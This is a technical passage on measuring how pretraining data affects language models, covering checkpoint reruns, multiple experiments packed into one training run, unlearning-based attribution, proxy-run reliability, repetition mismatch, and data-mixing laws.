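Detecting a one-point effect can take more than a dozen runs per arm, and few teams can afford to pretrain even two large models from scratch. Two cheaper designs become possible when a developer has released a model's checkpoints and the exact order of its training data. One reruns a short stretch of training from a checkpoint with some documents changed. The other puts many small experiments into a single full run. Both measure the effect of changing the training data, but they answer narrower questions than two complete runs would.

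### Rerunning a short stretch

Nadkarni and colleagues set out the first design as a recipe and tried it on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. To restart training properly, they needed both the weights at the checkpoint and the state of the optimizer, the part of the training program that decides how far to move each weight. Their first experiment was about simple facts, such as that Athens is the capital of Greece.

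1. Select the test items. They counted a fact as learned at the first checkpoint where the model answered correctly, provided that it also answered correctly at every later checkpoint they tested. They then picked the facts learned at one particular checkpoint.
2. Match documents to the items. They searched the text between the previous checkpoint and this one for documents that mentioned both names in a fact, here Greece and Athens. For a harsher test, they searched for documents that mentioned either name.
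3. Swap the documents. Unrelated documents from the next stretch of training took their place. In more than 96% of cases the new document had exactly as many tokens as the old one, so the altered stretch was no shorter.
4. Retrain from the previous checkpoint and test the selected items again.

The reruns lasted 500 steps for the smaller model and 150 for the larger one. Bordt and Pawelczyk needed 15 days on eight processors to train the smaller model for 100,000 steps. At that speed, 500 steps take less than two hours, so Nadkarni and colleagues could repeat each version of this experiment five times.

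Documents with both names made up 0.5 to 4.7% of the text. Without them, accuracy on the newly learned facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 points above the score for always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document with either name, 17 to 44% of the documents, stopped the learning completely. Accuracy on all the other facts hardly changed, so the models had not become worse in general. When the researchers instead moved documents with both names forward from the next stretch, the models learned some, but not all, of the facts early.

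This supports the causal reading of the correlation Kandpal and colleagues found, without the shorter training run that complicated their experiment. It also shows that counting documents with both names misses much of what a model learns from. The models may have learned the facts from earlier text, or by combining documents that each mention only one name.

### Why unchanged data needs a rerun too

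For three multiple-choice tests, Nadkarni and colleagues ranked documents by their similarity to each question and its correct answer, because exam questions often contain no pair of names to search for. They used two standard search methods. BM25 counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, while Dense Passage Retriever (DPR) compares embeddings. They swapped out the 1,000 highest-ranked documents for each question. To speed up learning, they swapped in high-ranked documents from the next stretch. The table gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over three reruns.

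| Questions and change | Test | Original data | Documents chosen by BM25 | Documents chosen by DPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just learned, documents removed | MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| | OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| | SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |
| Learned one stretch later, documents added | MMLU | 13.6 | 53.7 | 31.9 |
| | OpenBookQA | 14.9 | 34.5 | 25.3 |
| | SciQ | 11.9 | 59.4 | 49.6 |

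The researchers chose the questions in the top three rows because the model answered them all correctly at this checkpoint in the original run, and those in the bottom three rows because it answered them all incorrectly. The column for the original data shows the scores when they trained on exactly the same data again. On MMLU, the model scored 84.8 instead of 100 for the first group and 13.6 instead of 0 for the second.

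Nadkarni and colleagues attribute the differences to hardware randomness. A model that has only just learned something often gives competing answers nearly equal probability, so a slight disturbance can change its answer. The questions chosen because the model answered them correctly include some it got right by luck, and a second run may get those wrong. On MMLU, the altered run loses 53 points relative to the original checkpoint but 38 relative to the retrained baseline, so comparing it with the original checkpoint would overstate the effect of removing the documents.

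The scores after removal should also be compared with the score at the start of the stretch, which was zero because the newly learned questions were selected from those the model had answered incorrectly. A score of 46.8 therefore means that the model still learned nearly half of them in 150 steps, though some of this gain may be luck. A rerun with an equal number of randomly chosen documents swapped out would show how many fragile answers change when any text is replaced. The DPR results partly provide this comparison, because the researchers swapped the same number of documents per question and accuracy fell less. For the smaller model, removing the DPR documents lowered MMLU by only 3.8 points, compared with 13.8 for the BM25 documents.

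This is a useful way to compare measures of similarity, because removing the text that a better measure selects should lower the model's performance more. BM25 did better on all three tests, probably because it found more documents that contained the answer. Nadkarni and colleagues used GPT-5 to judge a sample of the highest-ranked documents, and it rated only 10 to 61% of them as sufficient to answer the question, depending on the test and the method. Removal might have had a larger effect with more accurate matching.

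### An effect measured early may not last

A short rerun measures how the documents in one stretch of training affect the model immediately after that stretch. The model has already trained on everything before the stretch, including similar documents, so the result can differ from the effect of removing such documents from the whole run. The effect could also change if training continued, because later documents could teach the same facts or the model could forget what it learned from the altered stretch.

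*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* measured the forgetting in a much longer rerun. Researchers at KTH in Stockholm repeated the whole 50-billion-token mid-training stage of OLMo 2 1B. They flipped a coin to choose one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, and inserted the chosen documents in place of 0.135% of the tokens. The effect of an inserted document is the gain in its average log-probability per token, minus the same gain for the partner they left out. The table shows this effect for documents that the model trained on once. The last column is the product of the two before it.

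| Inserted | Effect at the next checkpoint | Fraction left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 4,000 of 23,852 steps | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

Early documents had four times the initial effect of late ones but then lost most of it, so the finished model showed neither the effect of timing nor the forgetting. The two patterns cancelled because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, fell steadily to zero during this stage. Late documents changed the model less, but little training followed to undo their effect. The reruns by Nadkarni and colleagues took place very early in pretraining and ended immediately after the change to the data, so the large effects they found may be weak evidence about the finished model.

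### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk used the second design. They trained OLMo 2 1B from scratch on 210 billion tokens, with the same starting weights as the official run and the same documents in the same order, except for 3.7 billion tokens (1.8%) used for ten experiments. They compared the result with the official run. Because its developers had planned a much longer run, Bordt and Pawelczyk took its checkpoint at step 90,000 and trained it for 10,000 more steps, lowering the learning rate to zero as they did in their own run. This took about a tenth of the compute of a full run.

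One of the experiments measured the effect of contamination. It used questions from seven benchmarks and inserted them, with their correct answers, a different number of times:

| Times inserted | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 8,000 |
| 12 | 5,000 |
| 36 | 2,000 |
| 144 | 2,000 |

The model scored about 1 point higher on questions it had trained on 4 times than on held-out questions, and 19 points higher on questions it had trained on 144 times. With groups of this size, the standard error of the 1-point difference is about 0.75 points, so four repetitions may have had no effect. The 19-point difference is far too large to be chance. Contamination had a larger effect in larger models, so the 1-point difference may not hold elsewhere.

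In another part of this experiment, Bordt and Pawelczyk inserted questions only during an early part of training. By the end of training, most of the advantage had disappeared. It remained statistically significant for the questions repeated 144 times and for the least repeated questions, but not for those in between. Repetition would not explain this pattern, and the researchers suspect that the groups of questions differed slightly to begin with. Testing a model that had never trained on any of the questions would show whether they did.

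The experiment on mathematics comes closer to testing the similarity hypothesis. It added 500,000 artificial word problems, which made up 0.09% of the training data and needed at most 10 steps to solve. The table shows accuracy on new problems of the same kind, with three solved examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 4%.

| Steps needed | Official model | Model trained with the problems |
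|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.2 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 72.9 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 40.4 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 9.1 |
| 12 | 2.6 | 6.4 |

A tiny amount of closely matched text had a very large effect here, but the problems have an unusual format and use arithmetic in which numbers return to zero after 22. Ordinary web text contains almost nothing like them, so even a little training on them would likely help. The same number of extra pages about a common school subject might make no measurable difference.

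A single run also allows experiments that adjust the training data as the model learns. To find out how much text a model needs to learn a fact, Bordt and Pawelczyk took four texts about invented subjects, such as a government on Mars, from an existing dataset and had a language model paraphrase them. They tested the model they were training every 1,000 steps, and the program inserted more paraphrases over the next 1,000 steps if the model was behind schedule and fewer if it was ahead. The paraphrases of all four texts made up 0.012% of the training data, and by the end the model answered 25% of the questions about these subjects correctly.

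### When one experiment affects another

All ten results come from the same model, so one experiment could change the outcome of another. This is called interference. Let Yᵢ(S) be the outcome of experiment i in a run that contains the set of experiments S. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the experiments independent if

Yᵢ({i}) has the same distribution as Yᵢ({i} ∪ T)

for every experiment i and every set T of the others. In other words, the result of an experiment must not depend on which other experiments share the run. If this holds, comparing a run that contains all ten with a run that contains none gives the same effect, for each experiment, as ten separate runs would.

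Checking the condition directly is hopeless, because each of ten experiments can share a run with 512 different sets of the other nine. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore use a short test before the main run. They start from a checkpoint of the official model and train it for 100 steps, with data from one experiment replacing about 1% of the text. Afterwards they measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not just that one. Doing this for each experiment in turn fills a table whose entries are

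Yᵢ({j}) − Yᵢ(∅)

which is the change in outcome i caused by the data of experiment j. One more rerun includes the data from every experiment at once. To see how much the scores move by themselves, they also train the checkpoint for 2,000 steps on unaltered data and test it every 100 steps.

They first tried the test on benchmarks they expected to be related. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, by 6.2 points, which shows that the test can detect interference. Among their own experiments, they found no interference that stood out from ordinary fluctuations, including when they repeated the test with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models.

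The most important gap in the test is that its pairwise entries don't correspond to the definition. Each entry shows whether experiment j changes outcome i by itself, while independence also requires that j doesn't change the *effect* of experiment i. In this invented example, experiment 1 inserts facts about a fictional country and experiment 2 inserts a large amount of repeated text:

| Data in the run | Accuracy on the facts |
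|---|---|
| Neither experiment | 0 |
| Experiment 2 only | 0 |
| Experiment 1 only | 25 |
| Both | 15 |

The entry for experiment 2's effect on the facts is zero, although experiment 2 reduces what the model learns from experiment 1 by 10 points. The rerun with all the data might reveal the problem but would not identify the cause, and a third experiment with the opposite effect could hide the problem.

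The test can also miss interference that takes longer than 100 steps to build up or that is smaller than the ordinary fluctuation, which was around 1 point for the mathematics problems. It does not work for experiments that depend on the absence of text. One of the ten experiments tested whether a model can complete passages that the researchers had removed from its training data. A checkpoint that has already trained on those passages cannot be used to test this, even if they are left out for another 100 steps.

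The final model's results are also somewhat reassuring. It scored 55.15% on the 10,000 questions that it never trained on, compared with 55.51% for the official model, so the contamination had not noticeably raised scores on other questions. Their losses on ordinary text were 2.610 and 2.609. The run also reproduced the main findings of five earlier studies that had used separate runs. However, Bordt and Pawelczyk checked for the same patterns, not the same numbers, so they would have missed interference that changed the size of an effect by, say, a fifth.

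A slower but more direct check is to train separate models. *Hubble* (2025), a set of models for studying memorisation, includes one model trained with three groups of inserted text, on copyright, privacy and test contamination. It also includes three 1-billion-parameter models, each trained with one of these groups, for comparison with the first.

Interference can be larger than the effect under study. In the KTH rerun, inserting an arXiv paper a single time raised its log-probability by 0.023 per token more than its partner's. But the partners, which the model had never trained on, also gained 0.042 per token. About 90% of the inserted tokens came from arXiv, so the model had apparently become better at scientific papers in general. Seed noise doesn't explain the gain, because two runs of the official recipe with different seeds differed by only 0.0001 on average on documents that neither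 had trained on. Without the partners, the researchers would have estimated the effect of including a paper at about 0.065, nearly three times the estimate with them.

The coin flips solved this problem because both documents in a pair benefited from the other insertions, so subtracting one gain from the other removed the shared part on average. The shared part is the more interesting result for studying similarity, because it suggests that training on similar documents makes a new document easier to predict, although the effect is on loss and not on a downstream task.

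### Why large changes in composition need their own runs

The design suits experiments in which a small amount of text has a strong effect on a specific outcome. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against using it to change a large part of the corpus, because that could alter the model's general behaviour and so affect every other experiment. When they replaced 5% of the text in the short reruns with data from a single experiment, the loss on ordinary text began to rise. The chemistry team's exam-like pages would take up 10% of the corpus, over five times as much as all ten experiments together.

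A second difficulty is that a run has only one composition. If one experiment raises the share of code by 10 points and another raises the share of mathematics by 10, both by replacing web text, the model trains on a mixture that neither experiment was meant to test. Comparing it with the official model measures only the combined effect of the two changes. Experiments on contaminated questions avoid this problem because the model can train on some questions and not on others.

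The team could copy this by dividing chemistry into 200 narrow topics and adding a few pages on 100 of them, chosen at random. Suppose scores then rose by 5 points on those topics and by 3 on the others, compared with the official model. The 2-point difference would be the benefit of having pages on the same topic, but it would leave out the 3 points that the pages added across chemistry, which are most of the effect the team wants to measure. Comparing against the official model would include those 3 points, but with one run on each side, the team could not tell them from run-to-run noise.

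### One passage in one batch

Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured the effect of the smallest possible change to a corpus, a single example, with everything else kept the same. They trained 32 copies of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, on 2.5 billion tokens of web text, using eight seeds and four versions of the data. In three versions, one row in the batch at step 200 contained a 194-token passage that was about a real drummer, was about an invented person, or consisted of random characters. The fourth version kept the original row, so each of the 24 altered models had an unaltered twin with the same seed. The models in each pair were bit-for-bit identical until step 200, so there was no run-to-run noise between them before the data changed.

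The researchers measured learning by comparing models that had trained on a passage with models that had a different passage in the same place. Fifty steps later, the models that had trained on the passage had a lower loss on it, by 0.044 for the drummer and 0.039 for the invented person, and both losses were lower in all eight seeds. At the end of training, after 9,536 steps, the researchers could no longer detect either effect.

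The evidence for forgetting is stronger for the passage about the invented person than for the one about the drummer. With eight seeds, the final comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.025 for the invented person, so an effect that had stayed at 0.039 would probably have shown up. For the drummer, the effect would have had to be 0.079 to have the same chance of detection. That is nearly twice its size at the start, so the researchers could have missed it even if it hadn't shrunk at all.

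The twins were a poor baseline for this measurement, much as unmatched documents were in the KTH study. By the end, one group of altered models differed from its twins by 0.052 on a passage it had never trained on, which was larger than the original effect of training on either passage.

Changing one row in about 2.4 million moved the altered models' final weights away from their twins' by 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. Random characters moved the weights as far as prose did, so the distance doesn't measure what a model learned from the passage. Speck and Shepard also mixed the weights of each altered model and its twin in varying proportions and measured how far the loss rose. The rise was only 3% of the rise between different seeds, so the two models had reached much the same solution despite their different weights.

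Unlike a rerun from a late checkpoint, this experiment compares a model that trained on a text with one that never did. But it cannot measure the effect of a whole source. A thousand passages on a subject may reinforce each other, and we can learn little about their combined effect from a single passage that the model forgets. In the KTH study, the effect on a document's own log-probability grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, from 0.023 for one copy to 0.73 for 32. No such rule is known for different documents on the same subject, or for benchmark scores.

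### Attribution and unlearning

Researchers can also try to estimate the effect of training data without retraining. Data attribution methods start from the gradient, which gives the direction to move the weights to reduce the loss on a given text. Training on a document should help with a test question if their gradients point the same way, and hurt if they point in opposite directions.

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, applied this to the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers sorted 5.68 million documents into 576 groups by topic and format and averaged the scores in each. The groups that seemed to help with SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about everyday social situations, were quite different from those that seemed to help with three tests of science and social science.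 The groups' scores for SocialIQA correlated at 0.06 to 0.22 with their scores for the other tests, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with each other.

The researchers tested these predictions by unlearning, which means training a finished model further to make it worse at chosen text. For each of 24 topics, they compared unlearning the text with the highest attribution scores to unlearning randomly chosen text from the same topic. They repeated this with three seeds, giving 72 pairs. The table shows how many more points of accuracy the model lost when it unlearned the high-scoring text than when it unlearned the random text.

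| Test | Extra loss (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Attribution picked out text that mattered for SocialIQA. It did little or no better than random choice for the two MMLU tests, and slightly worse for ARC-Challenge. According to a later summary from MATS, a research training programme, the unlearning results also held for two other open models with different corpora, although the helpful text differed for each.

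Unlearning is a stronger test than a correlation, but an unlearned model differs from one that never trained on the text. A model pretrained without the text would have trained on other text instead, whereas unlearning puts nothing in its place. Unlearning can also damage related abilities. For example, much of the text that scored highest for SocialIQA is dialogue, and a model that gets worse at dialogue may have trouble with the wording of the questions. The random text from the same topic controls for some of this damage, but not for damage from the format.

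Conversely, unlearning can make knowledge harder to use without removing it. For example, the knowledge that O'Brien and colleagues suppressed after pretraining soon came back with further training. All 72 pairs also started from the same pretrained model, so the narrow interval for SocialIQA does not measure how much the result would vary across repeated pretraining runs.

Attribution is most useful for deciding which sources to test in a controlled experiment, but it can take a lot of compute. Matlin and colleagues used about 37,000 processor-hours, roughly 13 times as many as Bordt and Pawelczyk needed to pretrain their smaller model with all ten experiments.

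## Carrying results from small runs to large ones

Most developers save compute more simply, by training a small model on each candidate corpus and then training the large model on whichever corpus did best. The small runs are called proxy runs, and the large one is the target run. This method works only if the corpora keep the same ranking as models grow, which isn't guaranteed. A 3-point difference between two 150-million-parameter models shows the effect of the data at that size and training length, and the difference could shrink or reverse in a larger model.

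### How often small models pick the right corpus

To find out how well proxy runs predict results at larger scale, researchers also have to train large models on the corpora that a developer would have rejected. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) did this for 25 corpora, with models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds for each combination of size and corpus, or 1,050 models in all. Some of the corpora were well-known collections, such as C4, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline, and others were variants made by filtering more strictly, removing code or Reddit posts, or mixing two collections in different proportions. A full run used about 100 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens for the largest models. Only the largest models completed full runs with all three seeds.

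The researchers measured success by decision accuracy. Let y be a corpus's average score over three seeds at 1 billion parameters and ŷ the score that the proxy runs predict. Then

decision accuracy = fraction of pairs (A, B) for which ŷ_A − ŷ_B has the same sign as y_A − y_B

Ranking the 25 corpora by the scores of 150-million-parameter models put about 80% of the 300 possible pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were averages over ten multiple-choice benchmarks in cloze format. Each of these proxy runs takes about 2% of the compute of a target run, so testing all 25 corpora takes about half the compute of one target run.

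Developers can also fit a scaling law, which is a formula that describes how performance changes with compute, to runs of several sizes and extend it to the target. The default version in the study has two steps:

L(C) = A / C^α + E

accuracy = a / (1 + exp(−k(L − L₀))) + b

A scaling law can predict accuracy in two steps. The first predicts loss from compute, including a term for the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and the second converts loss to accuracy along an S-shaped curve. In principle, a scaling law can predict that one corpus will overtake another, which a ranking at one size can't do. But none of the eight versions that Magnusson and colleagues tried made better decisions than a single-size ranking with the same compute. Even when fitted to every size below 1 billion parameters, the most accurate version missed the target accuracy by 2.6 points on average. An error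 that large can easily reverse the order of two corpora that are a point apart, unless the errors for both go in the same direction.

The success of the simple ranking suggests that few corpora overtook each other between 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The measured curves often crossed, but Magnusson and colleagues note that real crossings are hard to distinguish from noise.

### What 80% means for a close pair

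Decision accuracy counts every pair of corpora equally, whether their scores differ by 10 points or a tenth of a point, so easy pairs raise the average. Suppose half of the 300 pairs are far apart and the small models rank 98% of them correctly. They can then reach 80% overall by ranking only 62% of the close pairs correctly, which is not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

This matters for controlled experiments because arms that differ in only one respect will often perform similarly. The chemistry team's two arms share 90% of their tokens, while the DataDecide corpora include whole collections built by different organisations. Small runs will therefore probably predict the arm that does better at large scale less than 80% of the time, unless the exam-like pages have a large effect.

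The target results are noisy too. The highest standard deviation among seeds in the study is 2 points. At that level, the difference between two three-seed averages has a standard error of 1.6 points, and if one corpus is better by 1 point on a task, the study will record the wrong winner about 27% of the time.

The 80% is the share of pairs ordered correctly, not the chance that the top corpus in the proxy runs is the best one. With 60 of the 300 pairs in the wrong order, the average corpus is misplaced relative to about five of the other 24. Decision accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the difference. A proxy experiment could correctly predict which of two corpora will do better while badly overestimating its lead.

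### Which tasks and scores carry over

The average over ten benchmarks hides large differences between tasks. ARC-Easy rankings were predictable with about 100,000 times less compute than the target model used. On HellaSwag, SocialIQA and WinoGrande, the smallest runs were of little use, and predictions improved only once compute passed a threshold. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, nothing smaller than a partly trained target model predicted rankings better than chance.

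The choice of measure can lower the compute needed. For most small models, the raw probability of the correct answer predicted the target ranking at least as well as accuracy did. With probability measures, MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP became more than 80% predictable from 0.01% of the target compute. On the two programming tests, small models almost never produce a correct program, so their accuracy can't be used to judge the corpus. Predictions for two mathematics tests stayed near chance with every measure, unless the researchers also scored the target models by probability.

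These raw probabilities were better predictors on several tasks than the shares recommended earlier for small models, which divide each answer's probability by the total for all the options. Surprisingly, the total probability of all the answers, right and wrong, predicted about as well as the probability of the right answer alone. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total may reflect how much text from the task's domain the model was trained on.

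A developer can use the raw probability of the correct answer to choose a corpus without knowing why it rose. The cause matters to a researcher who wants to know whether the model learned any chemistry, because a corpus full of quizzes might raise the probability of every answer. The researcher can also measure the correct answer's share of the total probability across the answer options. Without another run, a report can then give the raw probability as a forecast and the share as evidence of what the model knows. For proxy runs with more than about a tenth of the target compute, accuracy and the share tended to predict better than the raw probability.

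### Repetition mismatch

A proxy run usually has fewer training tokens as well as fewer parameters, which causes a problem when a source is small. Suppose a source contains 10 billion tokens and makes up 20% of the training tokens in both runs. A proxy run of 25 billion tokens draws 5 billion from the source, so the model trains on half of it once. A target run of 1 trillion tokens draws 200 billion, so the model trains on the whole source 20 times. The proxy run therefore measures the value of fresh text from the source, not of text repeated many times.

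Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, argue that this is a main reason why mixtures chosen in short runs fail in longer ones. If T is the number of training tokens, h the source's share and n its size in tokens, then

repetition count = T × h / n

Shortening the run by a factor of S divides the count by S. To prevent this, the experimenter can keep only 1/S of the source's documents:

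(T/S × h) / (n/S) = T × h / n

In the example, S is 40, so the proxy run should use a random 250 million tokens of the source. The run still draws 5 billion tokens from this subset, so it now makes 20 passes over it.

The researchers tested the method on mixtures of web pages from FineWeb with either WikiText, a set of good Wikipedia articles, or PubMed abstracts. WikiText has only 117 million tokens, and the target run used 3.74 billion. They trained models on many mixtures, varying the proportions in steps of 5 percentage points, and found the one with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText. For the 1.17-billion-parameter model in the full-length run, the best mixture was 85% web pages and 15% WikiText, or about five passes over WikiText.

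They then tried to predict that mixture from shorter runs of the same model. The table shows how far the predicted share of web pages was from the best share, where 0.10 means 10 percentage points. When they used several run lengths, they fitted a straight line to the results and extended it.

| Run lengths used | Tokens, as a percentage of the target run | Error without subsampling | Error with subsampling |
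|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest only | 6% | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| Two shortest | 19% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Three shortest | 44% | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| All four | 94% | 0.01 | 0.11 |

An error of 0.85 means that the mixture predicted to be best from the shortest run without subsampling contained no web pages. That mixture was reasonable for a run of 232 million tokens, in which the model would see WikiText only twice, but using it in the target run would mean 32 passes over WikiText. Subsampling removed most of the error without extra compute. With PubMed, it cut the error from 0.70 to 0.15.

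Subsampling was not better in every case. With two run lengths, the straight line did equally well, and with three or four it did better, though by then the experiment had used much of the compute it was meant to save. For a model with 30 million parameters, subsampling raised the single-run error from 0.25 to 0.55. That model did best with about 24 passes over WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText is only 7 million tokens, probably too few to learn much from.

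The short and long runs used the same model size, so the experiment isolates the effect of run length and doesn't show that results carry over from small models to large ones. The best repetition count fell from about 24 for the smallest model to about 5 for the two largest, so choosing a mixture with a small proxy model could result in too much of a scarce source even with matched repetition. Zhou and colleagues also measured only loss on the scarce source and trained just one model for most mixtures. When they reran a few mixtures, the loss changed by at most 0.0085, far too little to explain an error of 0.85.

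### Settings that suit one corpus and handicap another

Experimenters usually train every arm with the same settings, which seems fair. But the best settings can depend on the corpus. The most important one is the learning rate. Here are invented losses for two corpora at two learning rates:

| Learning rate | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 3.10 | 3.12 |
| 0.0006 | 3.11 | 3.08 |

A performs better than B at a learning rate of 0.0003. However, a developer who chose B would tune the learning rate before the target run and reach 3.08, which is better than the best result for A at any learning rate.

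Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a small change in learning rate can reverse which of two datasets performs better. They trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model on DCLM and on a version of DCLM with stricter removal of duplicates, using three seeds. At the lower of two similar learning rates, the ordinary version had a lower loss and a higher average score on five benchmarks, but at the slightly higher rate, the stricter version did better on both measures.

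The researchers argue that a corpus should be judged by its result after tuning. Tuning every proxy run would be expensive, so they propose training all proxy models at a tiny learning rate instead, about 0.00001 to 0.000001, which is 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The reasoning starts from a single update with learning rate η:

change in validation loss ≈ −η (g_val · g) + (η²/2) gᵀHg

Here g is the gradient of the training loss, g_val is the gradient of the validation loss and H describes the curvature of the validation loss. The first term is large when training on the training text and training on the validation text would change the weights in similar ways. The second term accounts for how an update can overshoot. Reducing η by a factor of 100 shrinks the first term by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 10,000, so the ranking then depends almost entirely on the first term.

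Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 corpora, in a project that took over 20,000 training runs. They tuned the target models separately for each corpus. When the proxy models were trained at ordinary learning rates, the rank correlation between proxy and target losses was below 0.75. With a small enough learning rate, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three types of proxy model. Rankings by benchmark scores also improved on nearly every test. Choosing a corpus with a proxy trained at an ordinary learning rate could raise the target's loss by more than 0.25.

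This is good evidence that part of the trouble with proxy runs comes from tuning and not from model size. It also slightly weakens the results of DataDecide, which set the learning rate by a formula that depends on model size but not on the corpus. Some of the corpora that won at 1 billion parameters might lose if the learning rate were tuned for each corpus. However, the targets in the tiny-learning-rate study also had at most 1 billion parameters, and no model was trained on its data more than once, so the method is untested on repeated sources.

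Training at a tiny learning rate is better suited to choosing a corpus than to measuring an effect. A model trained this way learns very little, so the size of its lead can't be used to estimate the lead of a normally trained model. Using this remedy to test the similarity hypothesis also risks circular reasoning. Wang and colleagues describe the first term of the formula as a measure of how similar the training and validation text are for the network, so ranking corpora by that term comes close to assuming that similarity determines performance.

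An experimenter with only two arms can take the more direct approach of training both at a few learning rates and comparing the best result from each. This estimates the effect of changing the corpus and then adapting the training settings to it, whereas the definition at the start held those settings fixed. The effect with adapted settings is more relevant to most practical decisions.

### Fitting a surface to many small runs

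All of these studies compare existing corpora. A developer who can choose any mixture of 17 sources needs to predict the results of untried mixtures. One way is to train many small models on random mixtures and fit a response surface, a formula that predicts the score or loss for any mixture.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, introduced a simple version:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile, ranging from almost none to almost all of a source.
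2. Train a model with 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture.
3. Fit a regression that predicts each model's loss on web text from the shares in its mixture.
4. Use the regression to predict the loss for a very large number of new mixtures, and average the best 100.
5. Train the large model on that average.

The 512 small runs together took about 2% of the compute of one run with 1 billion parameters and 25 billion tokens. RegMix tested the regression by training 64 models of the larger size on new mixtures. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97 when the regression used decision trees and 0.88 when it was linear. The model trained on RegMix's chosen mixture had a lower loss than all 64. For a fixed amount of compute, more small runs worked better than fewer, longer ones. For example, 512 runs of 0.2 billion tokens each worked better than 128 runs of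 0.8 billion.

This is a remarkable result for models with a thousandth of the parameters, but random mixtures of 17 sources differ greatly, and rankings are easy to predict when the differences are large. Among the 64 models, HellaSwag scores ranged from 33.0 to 43.4. The correlation would probably be much lower among 64 mixtures that all resembled a sensible corpus. The 0.97 correlation is also for loss on web text, not benchmark scores.

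Data mixing laws replace the general-purpose regression with a formula. In the version proposed by Ye and colleagues in 2024, the loss on one kind of text is

L = c + k exp(Σ tⱼ rⱼ)

where rⱼ is the share of source j, and tⱼ is negative if that source helps. For example, take c = 2, k = 1.5 and a single helpful source with t = −2. Raising its share from 0 to 10% lowers the loss from 3.50 to 3.23, while raising it from 50 to 60% lowers it only from 2.55 to 2.45. For validation text of unknown type, the law adds up several such terms. According to *Chameleon* (2025), the original work needed 20 mixtures and four sizes of proxy model.

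Researchers disagree about which formula to use. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compared the mixtures recommended by five methods, including RegMix and the exponential law. The mixtures from the paper's own extended linear model gave the lowest perplexity in all four test settings. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) attributes the inconsistent results of earlier methods to inaccurate estimates of the parameters in their mixing laws.

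The formulas also differ in how they treat model size. RegMix assumes that mixtures keep the same ranking at every size. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) points out that laws adding a mixture term to a separate size term make the same assumption, because the mixture that minimises the mixture term is then the best one for every model. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026) give evidence against this assumption in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*. They trained models of three sizes on a mixture of mathematics and factual text. Moving from the small model to the large one reduced the mathematics loss 2.4 times as much as moving from the small model to the medium one, and the factual loss 4.3 times as much.

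Their law therefore combines the mixture with the model's size M:

L = C + Σ Kᵢ / (ηᵢ^αᵢ × M^βᵢ)

where ηᵢ is the share of the corpus that teaches skill i. Each skill has its own βᵢ, so a larger model can need a different mixture. They fitted the law to models with up to 7 billion parameters, of which 150 million are active for any one token, and used it to choose a mixture for a model with 55 billion parameters, 1.2 billion of them active. The resulting benchmark scores were up to 3% higher than with earlier methods, at half the cost of finding the mixture. The mixture was for mid-training, so the result may not hold for a whole pretraining run.

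### What causal language adds when the experimenter chose the mixtures

The results of fitting a surface are easier to interpret than those of the similar regression on 92 open models. RegMix drew its mixtures at random instead of using ones developers had chosen, and it trained every model with the same recipe, so other factors could vary with the mixture only by chance. The fitted surface therefore describes the effects of changing the sources' shares, although each effect depends on what the added source displaces.

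Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalMix*, describe the same kind of experiment in the language of causal inference. They studied fine-tuning data, not pretraining data, in five categories: coding, mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and safety. For each of 512 runs, they drew a pool of examples and measured three features of it, which reflect its difficulty, complexity and writing quality. They then drew a random mixture T, took 100,000 examples from the pool in those proportions, trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters and recorded its average score Y. If X stands for the pool's features, their model is

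Y ≈ g(X) + θ(X) · log T

The term g(X) is the score expected from the pool in general, and θ(X) is the benefit of raising each category's share. This benefit can depend on the pool. For example, more mathematics might help when the examples are well written but not when they are poor. To estimate θ(X), the researchers predict both Y and log T from X, subtract the predictions from the actual values, and relate the two remainders. This procedure, called double machine learning, is designed to remove confounding by X.

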